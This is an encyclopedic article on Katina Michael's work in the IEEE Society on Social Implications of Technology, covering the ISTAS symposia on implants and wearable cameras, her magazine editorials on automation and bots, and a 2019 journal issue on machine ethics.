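# Katina Michael's work in the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology and its ISTAS symposia

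## The society, its symposium and Michael's route into them

Katina Michael is a professor at Arizona State University who studies the ethical, legal and social effects of new technologies, particularly electronic devices implanted in the body. Since 2007 she has belonged to the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), a small society within the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. As a volunteer, she chose the programme for two of its annual symposia, chaired a third, edited its magazine and founded its research journal. This work matters to the ethics of technology because SSIT brings engineers together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to discuss how engineering affects people, and its chairs and editors choose the papers and speakers. Michael held these posts while the discussion moved from chip implants and surveillance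 towards artificial intelligence.

### From a petition to a society

SSIT grew out of discontent among engineers. The society's president, Clinton Andrews, wrote in IEEE SSIT's *50 years of good trouble* (2022) that the headlines of the 1960s were full of nuclear war, pollution, unsafe products and ethical lapses in industry and government. Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist who took part in the disputes of those years, recalled in *Review of Engineers for Change* (2013) that managers overrode engineers on matters such as safety, usually for short-term financial reasons. He argued that lawyers' and doctors' ethics problems come mainly from their own bad behaviour, while engineers' come mostly from resisting employers who want to cut corners. Most engineers are employees, and teaching them to follow a code of ethics without defending them when they do so teaches them to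 get into trouble. Unger and his allies wanted the IEEE to defend them.

In early 1972 members petitioned for a group on the subject. How many signed is uncertain: Pessah (1972), in *From the editor*, gave a figure of over 400, and Kaufman (1977), in *A brief sketch of CSIT's history*, one of more than 600. The petitioners wanted engineers to become more sensitive to the impact of their technology on society, and to find ways of predicting and evaluating that impact. On 24 June 1972 the IEEE's Technical Activities Board voted to set up a Committee on Social Implications of Technology. (IEEE SSIT's *SSIT records archive* puts the committee's start in 1971, but the society's other histories agree on the June vote.)

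The committee's first newsletter followed in December. Pessah, its editor, promised discussion of electronic warfare, pollution, urban crime, electronic surveillance, and government and private data banks. Surveillance was therefore on the agenda some thirty-five years before Michael joined.

The committee had an early success with the case of three engineers at BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid-transit system, who had lost their jobs after raising concerns about the safety of its automatic train control. At the committee's urging, the IEEE filed a brief in their lawsuit in early 1975. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* gives the argument that an engineer's employment carries an implied obligation to practise ethically, so an employer who dismisses someone for doing so violates public policy. The parties settled out of court. The engineers later became the first winners of SSIT's Carl Barus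 Award for outstanding service in the public interest.

A further petition, in 1980, led the IEEE to turn the committee into a full society. Accounts date the change to 1981 or 1982. The IEEE's executive committee approved the society on 12 January 1981, subject to conditions listed in *News, notes, and comments* (1981), a notice in the original committee's periodical. The organisers had to submit a satisfactory constitution within six months, ensure that the society would not intrude on other IEEE bodies' work, and add the history of the field's social side to its statement of interests. Bogumil (1981) reported in *Social implications of technology* that final approval came on 6 June 1981. SSIT dates itself from 1982, when it took its present name. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (the Magazine), SSIT's quarterly for a broad readership, started in March of that year.

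The effort to defend individual engineers did not last. After 1995 a new IEEE ethics committee, with Unger among its leaders, opened a hotline for engineers facing ethical dilemmas or pressure from employers. The IEEE's executive committee closed it after a year, citing the danger of lawsuits, a reason Unger called spurious. His is the account of someone who lost the fight, but he also quoted an IEEE bylaw, still in force in 2013, that barred the ethics committee and its members from advising individuals.

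By then, Unger thought, SSIT was "a conventional scholarly organization" apart from its award. He put its membership at about 2,000, against more than 4,000 in 1987 for what he called the militant predecessor committee. The comparison is shaky, because by 1987 the committee had already been a society for about five years. Andrews judged SSIT's record more favorably and credited its members with persuading IEEE leaders to take ethics and humanitarian technology seriously. But in 2022 he too asked whether the social implications of technology had become "just another academic field". SSIT had largely stopped taking up engineers' cases and worked mainly through its meetings and publications, which Michael came to run.

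### How ISTAS works

The International Symposium on Technology and Society (ISTAS) is SSIT's main conference, and SSIT is its only financial sponsor. SSIT lists meetings in 1989, 1991 and 1993, and one every year from 1996. Most last two or three days. The host and theme change from year to year.

Volunteers run the symposium, as they do the rest of the society, and according to IEEE SSIT's *Presidents message* they take leadership positions for deliberately limited terms. A general chair is responsible for the whole symposium. A programme chair is responsible for the call for papers, which announces the subjects on which the organisers want work, and for selecting the papers and speakers. SSIT's board of governors monitors this work. The agenda in IEEE SSIT's *Board of Governors Meeting* (2010) listed conference reports as a separate item, next to the publications report.

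The themes before 2010 ranged widely:

- Toronto, 1991: preparing for a sustainable society
- New Brunswick, New Jersey, 1999: women and technology
- Amsterdam, 2003: technology, crime prevention and security
- New York, 2006: disaster preparedness and recovery

Hosts and chairs seem to have chosen themes that suited them and the moment, and the themes show no clear progression. Joseph Herkert, for example, chaired the 2002 meeting on information and communication technology and the 2009 meeting on a very different theme, sustainable development. A single year's theme, even implants or AI, is therefore poor evidence of where the society as a whole was heading.

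Of the seventeen symposia on the list up to 2009, fourteen took place in the United States or Canada and three in Europe. None were held in Australia, where Michael was working.

### From network planning to überveillance

Michael came to the field from the telecommunications industry. After a degree in information technology in Sydney, she worked from 1996 to 2001 at Nortel Networks, then one of the world's leading makers of telephone switching and network equipment, first as a graduate engineer and finally as a senior network and business planner. She reports in her *CV* that she took part in about 100 planning studies across Asia and North America. Such studies determine what equipment an operator needs, and where, to serve the customers it expects.

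Alongside the job, Michael began a doctorate at the University of Wollongong in 1997 and finished it in 2003. She studied the automatic identification industry, which makes bar codes, magnetic-stripe cards, smart cards, biometric systems and radio tags. These all let a machine recognise a thing or a person without anyone typing in a name. Her thesis used a "systems of innovation" framework, which explains a technology's development by the firms, institutions and rules around it, to describe the industry and predict where it would go. She was therefore studying what the industry would produce after wallet cards before she took up the ethics of it.

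Wollongong hired her as a lecturer in 2002. Much of her early teaching was on electronic business and IT strategy, but in 2004 she introduced a course on location-based services, which use the position of a phone or other device to offer its owner services or to tell someone else where the owner is. From 2004 to 2009 she directed a research group on the same subject with Andrew Corporation, a telecommunications equipment supplier. Her honours students wrote theses on tracking people by satellite positioning, the law of human microchipping in the United States and the uses of radio-frequency identification (RFID) in people.

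An RFID implant is a small chip under the skin that sends data by radio to a nearby reader, which also powers it. In 2007 Michael published an article on these implants with Amelia Masters, whose 2003 thesis was on the human uses of RFID. The same year, the Magazine published an article by Michael and Laura Perusco, another former honours student, that evaluated location-based services in terms of control, trust, privacy and security.

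A focus on national security made the work more political. In 2006 Michael started a series of annual workshops on the social implications of national security, with money from an Australian government-funded research network. The second workshop, held at Wollongong in 2007, was titled "From Dataveillance to Uberveillance and the Realpolitik of the Transparent Society". Dataveillance is an older word for monitoring people through the records they leave in databases. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), M.G. Michael, Katina Michael's regular co-author, coined "überveillance" in 2006 to denote embedded surveillance devices. The two Michaels then developed the idea together, using the word to mean constant electronic surveillance from devices on or inside the body.

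The word joins the two strands of her earlier research: automatic identification, which establishes who someone is, and location services, which establish where they are. A person can leave a card or a phone at home but not a chip under the skin, so an implant that did both jobs would continuously record a named individual's movements.

The implants of 2006 could not do this, because a chip that draws its power from a reader transmits nothing when no reader is near. Constant surveillance would require readers almost everywhere, or a different kind of device. Überveillance was then a forecast, like the predictive side of her thesis, and someone could accept the ethical worry while doubting that the technology was feasible. At least some people were willing to be implanted. According to the Magazine, hobbyists had set up an online forum at the start of 2006 to exchange advice on implanting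 and programming RFID chips, but posts accusing them of heralding the "mark of the beast" drove the forum underground.

The term's meaning also broadened with use. By 2013 Michael and Roger Clarke had applied it to the tracking of mobile phones, in an article listed in Arizona State University's *Katina Michael* with a title describing überveillance as something that "stalks the streets". This broader use makes the claim easier to defend, since phones do report their position through the day, but it loses part of what had distinguished überveillance from ordinary location tracking.

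Michael became an IEEE member in 2005. In 2007 she joined SSIT and the Magazine's editorial board. In 2008 she reviewed papers for ISTAS and joined the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, while her research with Andrew Corporation was still running. By the time SSIT gave her a symposium programme to put together, she had planned networks for the industry, studied tracking with one of its suppliers and begun to campaign on privacy.

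### The 2012 history of the field

A few years later she helped write the society's history. SSIT received an invitation in late 2011 to contribute to the centennial issue of *Proceedings of the IEEE*, a journal for engineers in every field. Michael (2012) recalled in a Magazine editorial, *Social Implications of Technology*, that she and four other members of the society, Karl Stephan, Emily Anesta, Laura Jacobs and M.G. Michael, collaborated intensely for two months.

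*Social Implications of Technology* (Stephan, Michael and colleagues, 2012) describes SSIT's subject matter as the social implications of "a wide variety of technologies", with none singled out. In an earlier history, *Notes for a History of the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology*, Stephan (2006) observed that it is hard to think of a technology without social implications, so in principle every IEEE member should find something of interest in SSIT. In practice, he added, SSIT is seldom the main reason that anyone joins the IEEE. Such a wide remit leaves the choice of subjects to whoever is organising and editing at the time. It also meant that SSIT could take up AI without redefining itself.

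AI had a modest place in Stephan and colleagues' 2012 paper. The abstract does not mention it, and the index terms include human-robot interaction and the social aspects of automation but not artificial intelligence. The machines they discussed as acting with less human direction were military and security systems, which they expected to have both good and bad consequences. They saw both dangers and opportunities in mobile, wearable and pervasive computing (computers built into everyday surroundings).

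They used the phrase "major social implications" only for implants, which they thought would lead to cyborgs and human-machine hybrids. They also raised the possibility that hardware might one day simulate a human mind or have one transferred into it, in which case humanity could redesign itself and "technology would become society". This is a kind of artificial intelligence that starts from the human being, but the abstract does not mention programs that make decisions about people's loans, jobs or medical care. Two of the five authors were specialists in implants, and überveillance is among the index terms, so the emphasis probably owes something to who was writing and may not match the ranking that SSIT's whole membership would have given.

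### Michael's posts in SSIT

The table gives her posts in order of date, with the people who shared the running of each symposium.

| Years | Post | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | Member of the Magazine's editorial board | |
| 2010 | Programme chair, ISTAS, Wollongong | Mark Gasson, general chair |
| 2012–2017 | Editor-in-chief of the Magazine | |
| 2013 | Programme chair, ISTAS, Toronto | Steve Mann, general chair; Ryan Janzen, organising chair |
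| 2020 | General chair, ISTAS, online (Phoenix, Arizona) | Roba Abbas, programme chair |
| From 2020 | Founding editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, SSIT's research journal | |

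## Symposia on implants, wearable cameras and surveillance, 2010 to 2017

SSIT held its first listed symposium in Australia at Wollongong on 7–9 June 2010. The official theme was "Social Implications of Emerging Technologies", but Michael lists the meeting in her CV as "Implantable Technologies", which describes her own interests better than it describes the programme.

### The 2010 programme and who ran it

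The topics came from a reference book on automatic identification and location-based services that Katina and M.G. Michael had published in March 2009. IEEE SSIT's call for papers, *2010 IEEE International Symposium on Technology and Society*, had a heading for each of these subjects. The other headings were social networking, nanotechnology, and privacy, security and human rights. Artificial intelligence and robots appear once, in a list under nanotechnology that also includes bionics, transhumanism and cyborgs. The organisers seem to have thought of AI as another technology that might merge with the human body.

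The proceedings (IEEE, 2010) contain 57 papers, and none has AI or robots in its title. Only five titles are plainly about implants or cyborgs, and Michael co-wrote two of them. Far more are about phones, location tracking, social networks and identity checks, and one is about electronic waste in Bangladesh. David Wallace's "Practitioner Accountability and Decision-making Technology" is the title closest to later arguments about AI.

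Sources differ on who ran the meeting. IEEE SSIT's *Conference history* lists Mark Gasson, a researcher at the University of Reading in England, as chair and Michael as programme chair. The call does not mention Gasson, and it lists Michael and her Wollongong colleague Holly Tootell together under "Organizing Committee and Program Committee Chairs". However, the call went out before October 2009, and by late May 2010 a news report named Gasson as chairman. Wilson (2010) quoted that report in *Implant risks*, a post to an Australian mailing list. Most likely Tootell chaired the organising committee and Michael the programme committee, with Gasson as general chair above them. Michael received the submissions, and dblp's *ISTAS 2010*, a page in an index of computing research, lists her as editor of the proceedings.

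Authors had to send a 200-word abstract by 2 October 2009 and a paper of 2,000 or 5,000 words by 13 November, and the committee promised decisions by 26 February 2010. On 15 February a reviewer wrote in a blog post, *Social Implications of Emerging Technologies* (2010), that the papers looked interesting. The organisers do not seem to have published how many submissions they rejected. Michael, the programme chair, had four papers in the proceedings. She was the sole author of one, on police collections of fingerprints and DNA. Nobody seems to have recorded who reviewed her papers.

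### A computer virus in an implanted chip

News outlets reported Gasson's contribution before the symposium opened. In *Human Enhancement*, Gasson (2010) described a study in which he was the only participant. On 16 March 2009 a surgeon injected an RFID chip in a glass capsule into his left hand. Older implants could transmit only a fixed number, but this one also had 2,048 bits of memory that an RFID reader could rewrite, enough for about 250 letters. The chip identified him to his university's computerised building and unlocked his phone. It also stored a profile of his movements and preferences, so a building he had never visited could adjust to him.

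Gasson then put malicious code into the chip's memory. When the building's system read the chip, the code copied itself into other users' records, and the system would then pass it on to their tags. Researchers in Amsterdam had done much the same in 2006 with an ordinary RFID label, but Gasson used a chip implanted in a person.

Gasson claimed that this made him the first human infected with a computer virus. The claim depends partly on the implant being a simple computer, which can carry a virus because it stores and rewrites data. It also depends on the implant being part of the person. People with pacemakers, hearing implants and chips often come to regard the device as part of themselves, so Gasson argued that infecting the device infects the person and violates their right to bodily integrity.

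Wilson, a former director of software engineering at a medical device company, rejected both claims. He wrote that Gasson was not "infected" in any meaningful way and that everyone already knew sophisticated medical devices could carry viruses. Wilson was largely right on the second point, since Gasson's references include a 2008 article on the security of implanted medical devices. The experiment also does not show how likely an attack would be, because Gasson had access to both the chip and the building's system.

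The argument about the body does not really depend on the experiment. Gasson's health was unaffected, but he called the episode "surprisingly personal" because "part of 'me' had been compromised", according to Scientific American's *Could Human and Computer Viruses Merge, Leaving Both Realms Vulnerable?* People might say the same of a hacked phone, but they can put the phone down. Gasson's more lasting point was that an implant is permanently linked to one person, so it is hard to revoke once compromised. Revocability also matters for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that select and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Once a hospital has built its routines around such a system, withdrawing it may itself cause harm.

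Gasson, the general chair, rejected the überveillance thesis, the forecast most closely associated with the programme chair. In his contribution to the programme, he wrote that the idea of using RFID to track someone covertly around the clock "betrays a fundamental misunderstanding" of the technology's limits.

### Cyborg rights and the precautionary principle

Gasson asked whether an implant belongs to the body, and Roger Clarke, in *Cyborg Rights*, considered how the law should respond. Clarke, a Canberra consultant and visiting professor who later wrote with Michael about phone tracking, defined a cyborg as any human with a prosthesis or an orthosis. A prosthesis restores a missing or defective function, as spectacles and pacemakers do. An orthosis, such as an identifying chip, extends what a person can do. The boundary between them can be hard to draw. Athletics' governing body barred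 the runner Oscar Pistorius from competing against able-bodied athletes at the 2008 Olympics because it thought his carbon-fibre legs gave him an advantage. He had the ban overturned because the governing body had not proved this.

Clarke drew twenty candidate rights from nine groups of cases. Some are freedoms, such as declining an implant or disconnecting from a device. Others place duties on other people or organisations. A transport company, for instance, could not turn away passengers who lack a chip. Clarke worried most about implants without real consent, where people either don't know about the implant or have no real choice. If chips became the normal way to pay a fare or cross a border, people could lawfully refuse one but might still find daily life very difficult. People may have just as little choice about autonomous systems. A job applicant, for example, may be able to refuse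 automated screening only by giving up the job.

Some of the rights on Clarke's list conflict, and Clarke did not rank them. People who receive implants would have a right to careful design and testing, while suppliers would have a right not to have liability imposed on them unless someone proved negligence. It is even harder to hold anyone accountable when the device itself selects the harmful action, because there may have been no careless human decision.

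Clarke did not think that problem urgent. He wrote that robot ethics had produced no concrete results since Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in 1942, but that robots had developed so slowly that the delay was perhaps "no great problem for mankind". Cyborgs, however, already existed, and he called the professional bodies "unacceptably inactive". He wanted the IEEE to exclude members who broke new codes on implants. The IEEE was unlikely to enforce such codes, since it had closed its own ethics hotline after a year.

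The philosopher Neil Levy had argued in 2003 that cyborgs pose no radically new challenge, an objection that Clarke cited but did not answer. Clarke's broad definition helps Levy's case. If spectacles make someone a cyborg, then disability law, product liability and the right to refuse treatment already cover much of Clarke's list. The protection for people without chips is easier to defend against this objection, since few of those laws were written with them in mind. Such rights are also difficult to enforce. *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, which discusses a later list of the same kind, questions how anyone could enforce a person's sovereignty over an electronic body against spyware, roughly the situation that Gasson had staged.

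Clarke wanted rules in place before the harm was certain. John Weckert, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, defended that attitude in general in *In defence of the precautionary principle* (2010). The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should hold back from an action that may do serious harm even when the evidence is incomplete. Critics call it paradoxical because stopping a technology may itself do harm, by denying people the benefits, so the principle seems to forbid its own use. Weckert examined this criticism and concluded that the principle is useful and not paradoxical.

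The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm have gone further than the paradox and rejected the precautionary principle as incoherent and irrational. A weak version, which holds that incomplete evidence is no excuse for doing nothing, avoids most of this criticism but gives little guidance. It does not settle how much evidence justifies how strict a limit, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the dispute over implants and cancer.

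### Opponents and users of implants

Katherine Albrecht, who founded the American campaign group Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering, gave a keynote against implants at Wollongong. According to the notes to her video *Tumours, Tracking, and Tyranny* (2011), she replaced another speaker at 24 hours' notice, and Michael had wanted a talk on radio tags in shops.

Albrecht also had a paper in the proceedings, a review of animal studies that she had first released three years earlier. *Microchip-Induced Tumors in Laboratory Rodents and Dogs* (Albrecht, 2007) covered eleven publications. In six studies of mice and rats, 0.8% to 10.2% of the animals developed tumours around their identification chips. The highest rate was among 177 mice whose genetic modification made them prone to cancer, and the rate in the other five studies was at most 4.1%. Two more publications each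 reported on a single dog with tumours at the chip.

The other three studies found no tumours, but they were small. The largest included 74 mice that carried a chip for two years, and a tumour rate of 1% would produce, on average, fewer than one tumour among them.

Albrecht wanted doctors to stop implanting chips in people immediately. She also wanted the roughly 2,000 people who already had them to receive a written warning and an offer of free removal. She accepted that humans seem less susceptible than rodents to tumours around foreign objects. But the rodents' tumours had mostly appeared after half a lifetime, so a similar effect in humans might take 30 or 40 years to show.

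Veterinarians had already responded to these claims in 2007, when the press reported them. In Veterinary Practice News' *Chip Claim Gets Under Oncologists' Skin*, Cheryl London, an oncologist at Ohio State University, said that four suspected cases among millions of chipped pets were not evidence. Even if the chips had caused all four, she said, the rate would be about one in 2.5 million. Rosemary LoGiudice of the American Veterinary Medical Association said that the mice came from a strain predisposed to cancer.

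LoGiudice's criticism applies well to the 177 modified mice but less well to the others, several of which belonged to a strain that researchers favour for its low rate of spontaneous tumours. London's figure is probably too low, because it depends on vets noticing and reporting cases. Albrecht pointed out that in Britain some small practices had filed several reports of problems with chips, while many large ones had filed none. But even if the true number of cases were a hundred times higher, the risk would be only about one in 25,000.

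Other experts took a middle position. Chand Khanna, a veterinary oncologist at the US National Cancer Institute, saw "some reason to be concerned" and wanted further investigation, according to RFID Journal's *Animal RFID Chip Implants Linked to Cancer*. The American Veterinary Medical Association also called for more research, as dvm360 reported in *Cancer and microchip link needs more research* (2007). Toxicologists have since accepted that microchip-associated tumors in rodents are rare but real enough to need standard recording rules, which an industry registry set out in *Best Practice Approach for Assessment of Microchip-associated Tumors in Preclinical Safety Studies* (2018). Researchers still do not fully understand how the tumors develop, according to *Sarcoma at the Site of a Transponder Implant*, a case report on a gecko.

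Albrecht was therefore right about rodents, but her evidence supports an immediate halt to implanting people only if one accepts a strong version of the precautionary principle. It better supports telling people about the studies before they agree to an implant. By her account, neither the manufacturer VeriChip nor the US Food and Drug Administration, which had cleared the company's implant in 2004, publicly mentioned the studies until September 2007.

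Consent was weakest in a study of Alzheimer's patients that VeriChip began in early 2007. Albrecht thought the patients were unlikely to understand what was happening to them. Clarke wrote in 2010 that he had found no reliable report of anyone being chipped involuntarily. This is hard to reconcile with the VeriChip study, because he also held that people with dementia cannot give informed consent.

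Some papers also covered people who had chosen to have chips implanted. Amal Graafstra, a well-known American hobbyist with implants, wrote a paper with the two Michaels on the issues facing people like him. He was both an author and the subject, so the paper is evidence of how one committed user saw implants, not of how most people would. The Michaels also contributed a case study of the Baja Beach Club, a Barcelona nightclub where some customers used an implanted chip to enter the VIP area and pay.

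The programme also included religious objections. M.G. Michael's paper was on the number 666 in the Book of Revelation, the source of the "mark of the beast" accusation against chips. Gasson dismissed that accusation in a footnote as scaremongering. Katina Michael did not limit the symposium to people who agreed with her about implants.

### Wearable cameras in Toronto, 2013

The main device discussed at ISTAS 2013 was the camera. The symposium met at the University of Toronto on 27–29 June, with Steve Mann, an engineering professor there, as general chair and Michael again as programme chair. Mann had been building and wearing computer vision systems for more than 35 years. His EyeTap makes the eye work as both a camera and a display, so a computer can add to or alter what the wearer sees.

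Michael was responsible for the programme, but Mann, the general chair, largely set the subject and brought in the main speakers. In the University of Toronto's *Wearable computing and augmented reality*, he predicted a camera in nearly every streetlight and computer vision in taps and toilets, and nearly the same sentences appear in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Call for Delegates and Patrons* (2013). Of the 36 papers that RankDBLP, another index of computing research, lists for the meeting, Mann wrote or co-wrote ten and Michael none. Google was already testing its own internet-connected glasses, so SSIT would probably have discussed the topic without either of them.

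The meeting's central idea was the contrast between surveillance and sousveillance, whose prefixes come from the French words for "above" and "below". Surveillance is watching by those in authority, such as the police or a shop's owners. Sousveillance is Mann's word for recording by ordinary people, such as a protester filming the police with a wearable camera. In his keynote, Mann called sousveillance "the veillance of integrity, of honesty" and proposed "veillance" as a neutral term for both kinds of watching (University of Toronto, 2013).

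The argument for sousveillance is that if only one side has a camera, only that side has a record when a dispute arises, which is unfair. Mann often pointed out that some shops ban customers' cameras but display QR codes that customers need a camera to read. Clarke's 2010 list had already included a freedom to observe and record others.

Bystanders, however, gain little from this arrangement. They have agreed to neither the shop's camera nor the customer's glasses, and Mann expected the glasses to show the names of people they recognised. The wearer does not necessarily control the recording either, since it may end up on a company's servers.

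Machine intelligence featured more than in 2010, though mostly in the speeches. AI was now a separate topic for papers, as was "humanistic intelligence", Mann's term for a person and a wearable computer working as a single system. Two of the three opening keynotes dealt with AI. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who was then a director of engineering at Google, said that technology improves exponentially while people expect steady change. He predicted that computers would eventually go inside the brain and connect it to the cloud. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that machines would soon need more common sense, the millions of small facts that adults use to get by in the world.

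The three speakers also co-wrote a paper, "The society of intelligent veillance". The title combines Mann's word "veillance" with Minsky's theory of the "society of mind", in which intelligence emerges from many simple processes. It suggests extending that theory to people and machines that watch one another. The talks by Mann and Kurzweil fit this idea, since both treat machine intelligence as something that people wear or absorb.

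Of the other titles, only Emil Petriu's, on perception and control in androids, is plainly about a machine that acts by itself. Such machines raise a different problem of control, because a person facing one that someone else operates may have no way to switch it off, whereas the wearer of a camera can take it off.

Bookman (2013), who reported on the symposium for the Magazine, found that some attendees were most interested in the EyeTap and Google's glasses, and others in the social and ethical implications.

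### The national security workshops

Michael had more say over the workshops on the social implications of national security, which she had started in 2006. The tenth took place in Sydney on 9 August 2017, alongside that year's ISTAS, for which SSIT lists other chairs. A notice in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) called the workshop the eleventh. The series began as an annual one but, by either count, had missed at least one year.

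The 2017 workshop was about biometrics and regulation, according to IEEE SSIT's *10th Workshop on Social Implications of National Security*. Michael organised the one-day event with Rob Nicholls, Monique Mann and Peter Leonard. Biometric systems recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits. They are part of the automatic identification industry that she had studied for her doctorate, but they need no card or chip.

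A camera can capture a face from a distance, without the person's consent or knowledge. Facial data is also harder to revoke than an implanted chip, which a surgeon can remove, because nobody can issue a new face after a data theft. If a facial recognition system matches the wrong person and a police officer acts on the result, a regulator has to decide whether to hold the officer, the agency or the supplier responsible. Responsibility is even harder to assign with autonomous systems, which may act on a match without an officer's involvement.

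## Editing the society's magazine and founding its research journal

Michael edited the Magazine from 2012 to 2017. Each year it devoted a special issue to selected ISTAS papers, so in 2013 she both chose the papers for the Toronto symposium and edited the periodical that would reprint some of them. She had worked on both a symposium and the Magazine before. In 2011 she and M.G. Michael guest-edited an issue that took its title from the Wollongong symposium. The special issues meant that papers on subjects such as wearable cameras could reach readers who had not attended, but a few volunteers had a large say in both what SSIT discussed and what it published.

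### The Magazine under Michael

In 2015 an IEEE committee reviewed SSIT's periodicals, as it does every five years. Michael published many of the review's figures that December in an editorial, *Reflecting on the Contribution of T&S Magazine to the IEEE*. They cover 2010 to mid-2015, which includes nearly two years under her predecessor, Keith Miller.

In that time the Magazine published 272 items, including 131 peer-reviewed articles. The rest included 35 book reviews, opinion columns, interviews and some fiction. Counted once for each item they wrote, 37% of authors were in the United States, 30% in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, 26% in Asia and the Pacific, and 4% in Canada. Michael credited Miller with starting the effort to bring in authors from more countries. The regional figures don't show every gap, and she wanted to recruit more people from Africa and South America. She gave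 no number for submissions, but in an earlier editorial, *IEEE T&S Magazine* (Michael, 2012), she had reported that the number of good submissions from abroad was growing fast.

She also analysed the article titles. The main themes she listed were humanitarian engineering, engineering education, ethics, sustainability, and privacy, security and trust, and they did not include AI.

Michael introduced a new design, more kinds of article that did not need peer review, and an online submission system to help clear a backlog of accepted papers. An article could be published ahead of others if it suited an issue's theme or a subject in the news.

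The Magazine's impact factor, roughly the number of citations in a year per article from the previous two years, had reached 0.56, its highest in five years. Michael noted that this was slightly above the 0.52 of *Ethics and Information Technology*, a specialist journal. But the Magazine published only 24 to 28 peer-reviewed papers a year, so a few well-cited ones could account for the difference. Readers downloaded its articles about 48,000 times in 2014, which put the Magazine around 150th of 338 IEEE publications.

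In 2017, her last year as editor, SSIT gave Michael its Brian M. O'Connell Award for distinguished service. O'Connell had built up the society's membership and its alliances with other groups. Earlier winners listed in IEEE SSIT's *Brian M. O'Connell Award* include Joseph Herkert and Clinton Andrews. The award recognises work for the society, so it doesn't show that SSIT agreed with her about implants or überveillance.

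### Editorials on automation, bots and robots

Michael wrote about automation in her 2016 editorial *When Uber Cars Become Driverless*. Her father had checked bottles in a Sydney glass factory for more than 25 years until machines took over his job in 1991. She did not mind the loss of that job, but she was troubled by his next one, mixing food additives by hand, which she believed had given him a respiratory illness. An unskilled worker who loses a job to a machine may have to take a worse one, and she expected the gap between skilled and unskilled people to grow.

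She thought the latest changes differed from earlier ones because machines, not other people, were replacing workers. Drivers had taken over from attendants when petrol stations went self-service, but at McDonald's a touch-screen kiosk was replacing the cashier. The distinction is less clear than she made it, because customers at a kiosk also do some of the cashier's work, as she herself complained.

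Michael predicted that Uber might not need drivers within two to five years, which would ruin those who had borrowed to buy cars. Five years later, Uber still relied on human drivers, although driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. She also wrote that she would never trust a self-driving car because her computer had caught too many viruses, a reason that would also apply to most modern aircraft.

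Michael's better question was about responsibility for a fatal accident. The American road safety regulator had told Google that it would treat the self-driving system, not anyone in the car, as the driver. Michael joked that a court might then have to sentence the computer to the scrap heap. Punishing a computer does nothing for the victims, so the law still has to hold a person or company responsible for the crash.

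She was firmer about this in *Bots Trending Now*, her June 2017 editorial on programs that post automatically on social media. She argued that bots are not neutral, because whoever releases them has a purpose. In Australia, the opposition leader Tony Abbott was gaining about 3,000 Twitter followers a day in 2013 when his following jumped overnight from 157,000 to 198,000. His party blamed an outsider for buying fake followers. In Syria, automated accounts flooded protesters' hashtags with messages that included scenic photographs, making reports of the uprising hard to find.

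Some of her evidence was weak. One unofficial audit classed 95% of Abbott's followers as fake, while monitoring companies put the share at about 41% of his most recent 50,000. Michael treated the second figure as confirming the first, but the two are far apart and cover different groups. She also suggested that bots had swayed the British referendum on leaving the European Union. Her main evidence was that 1% of sampled accounts had produced about a third of 1.5 million tweets, which measures posting activity but not its effect on votes. The Syrian case is stronger because flooding a hashtag works even if it persuades nobody.

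By then other contributors were also writing about AI. The contents page of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) for the same month lists articles by Miller on whether people can program ethics into AI and by Ansgar Koene on algorithmic bias. Marc Canellas had written on regulating autonomous weapons, according to IEEE SSIT's *Robotics*, an index of the Magazine's robotics articles.

Michael gave up the editorship at the end of 2017 but returned as lead guest editor of the March 2018 issue, on robots. In *Robots Socioethical Implications*, she and her three co-editors rejected the idea that AI and robots must be either "our destroyer or our savior", a phrase they took from the writer John Havens. They warned against promising too much, recalling a 1946 headline that claimed ENIAC, an early computer, could do almost everything except mind the baby. They thought robots still lacked common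 sense and emotional intelligence. Their most useful suggestion was to look at the intended consequences of robots as well as the unintended ones. For example, a military drone that kills its target has worked as intended, so better engineering will not settle whether anyone should have built it.

SSIT produced the issue jointly with *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine*, which published its own special section. *Socioethical Approaches to Robotics Development*, by Michael and the section's other guest editors, describes anthropologists, lawyers and philosophers working alongside engineers. The partnership brought SSIT's subject to people who build robots, many of whom would not otherwise have read SSIT's magazine.

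### The 2019 issue on machine ethics

Michael did her most detailed editorial work on autonomous systems in these years outside SSIT, for *Proceedings of the IEEE*, the general engineering journal that had printed the society's history in 2012. She edited its March 2019 issue on machine ethics with Jeremy Pitt, Vanessa Evers and Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots.

Most work on the ethics of AI concerns how developers and users should behave. Machine ethics asks how a machine can itself behave ethically. In their introduction, *Machine ethics* (2019), the four editors counted a machine as ethical if a rule or set of rules guides it in deciding how to act. They used four categories from the philosopher James Moor:

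- Ethical impact agents are machines whose effects people can judge ethically, such as a program that recommends loans.
- Implicit ethical agents are machines that their designers have built to avoid unethical outcomes.
- Explicit ethical agents can reason about ethics.
- Full ethical agents can make moral judgements and justify them, which by Moor's definition requires consciousness and free will.

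Winfield and colleagues wanted designers to make every system with a significant ethical impact at least an implicit ethical agent. They were much more cautious about explicit ethical agents. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. In one, a robot monitored a conversation between a patient and a health adviser and could warn the adviser, for example, that the patient had previously reacted badly to a medicine.

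Critics objected that such robots are merely very safe. The editors replied that when a passer-by stops a distracted child from walking into a hole, the act keeps the child safe but is also moral, because the passer-by means to help. They accepted that robots have no intentions, but argued that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. By that reasoning, a fence around the hole would also be ethical, since it too embodies somebody's good intentions. The editors also made a more limited claim, taken from a moral philosopher, that is easier to defend. It holds that such a robot can take into account one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action.

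It is also hard to test whether a machine is ethical. In one trial, five ethicists considered a program's decisions in several areas of care, and their agreement with it ranged from 75% to 100%. They disagreed most about whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. Even full agreement would show only that the program gave acceptable answers in those cases. The editors therefore preferred methods that also check the reasoning behind a decision.

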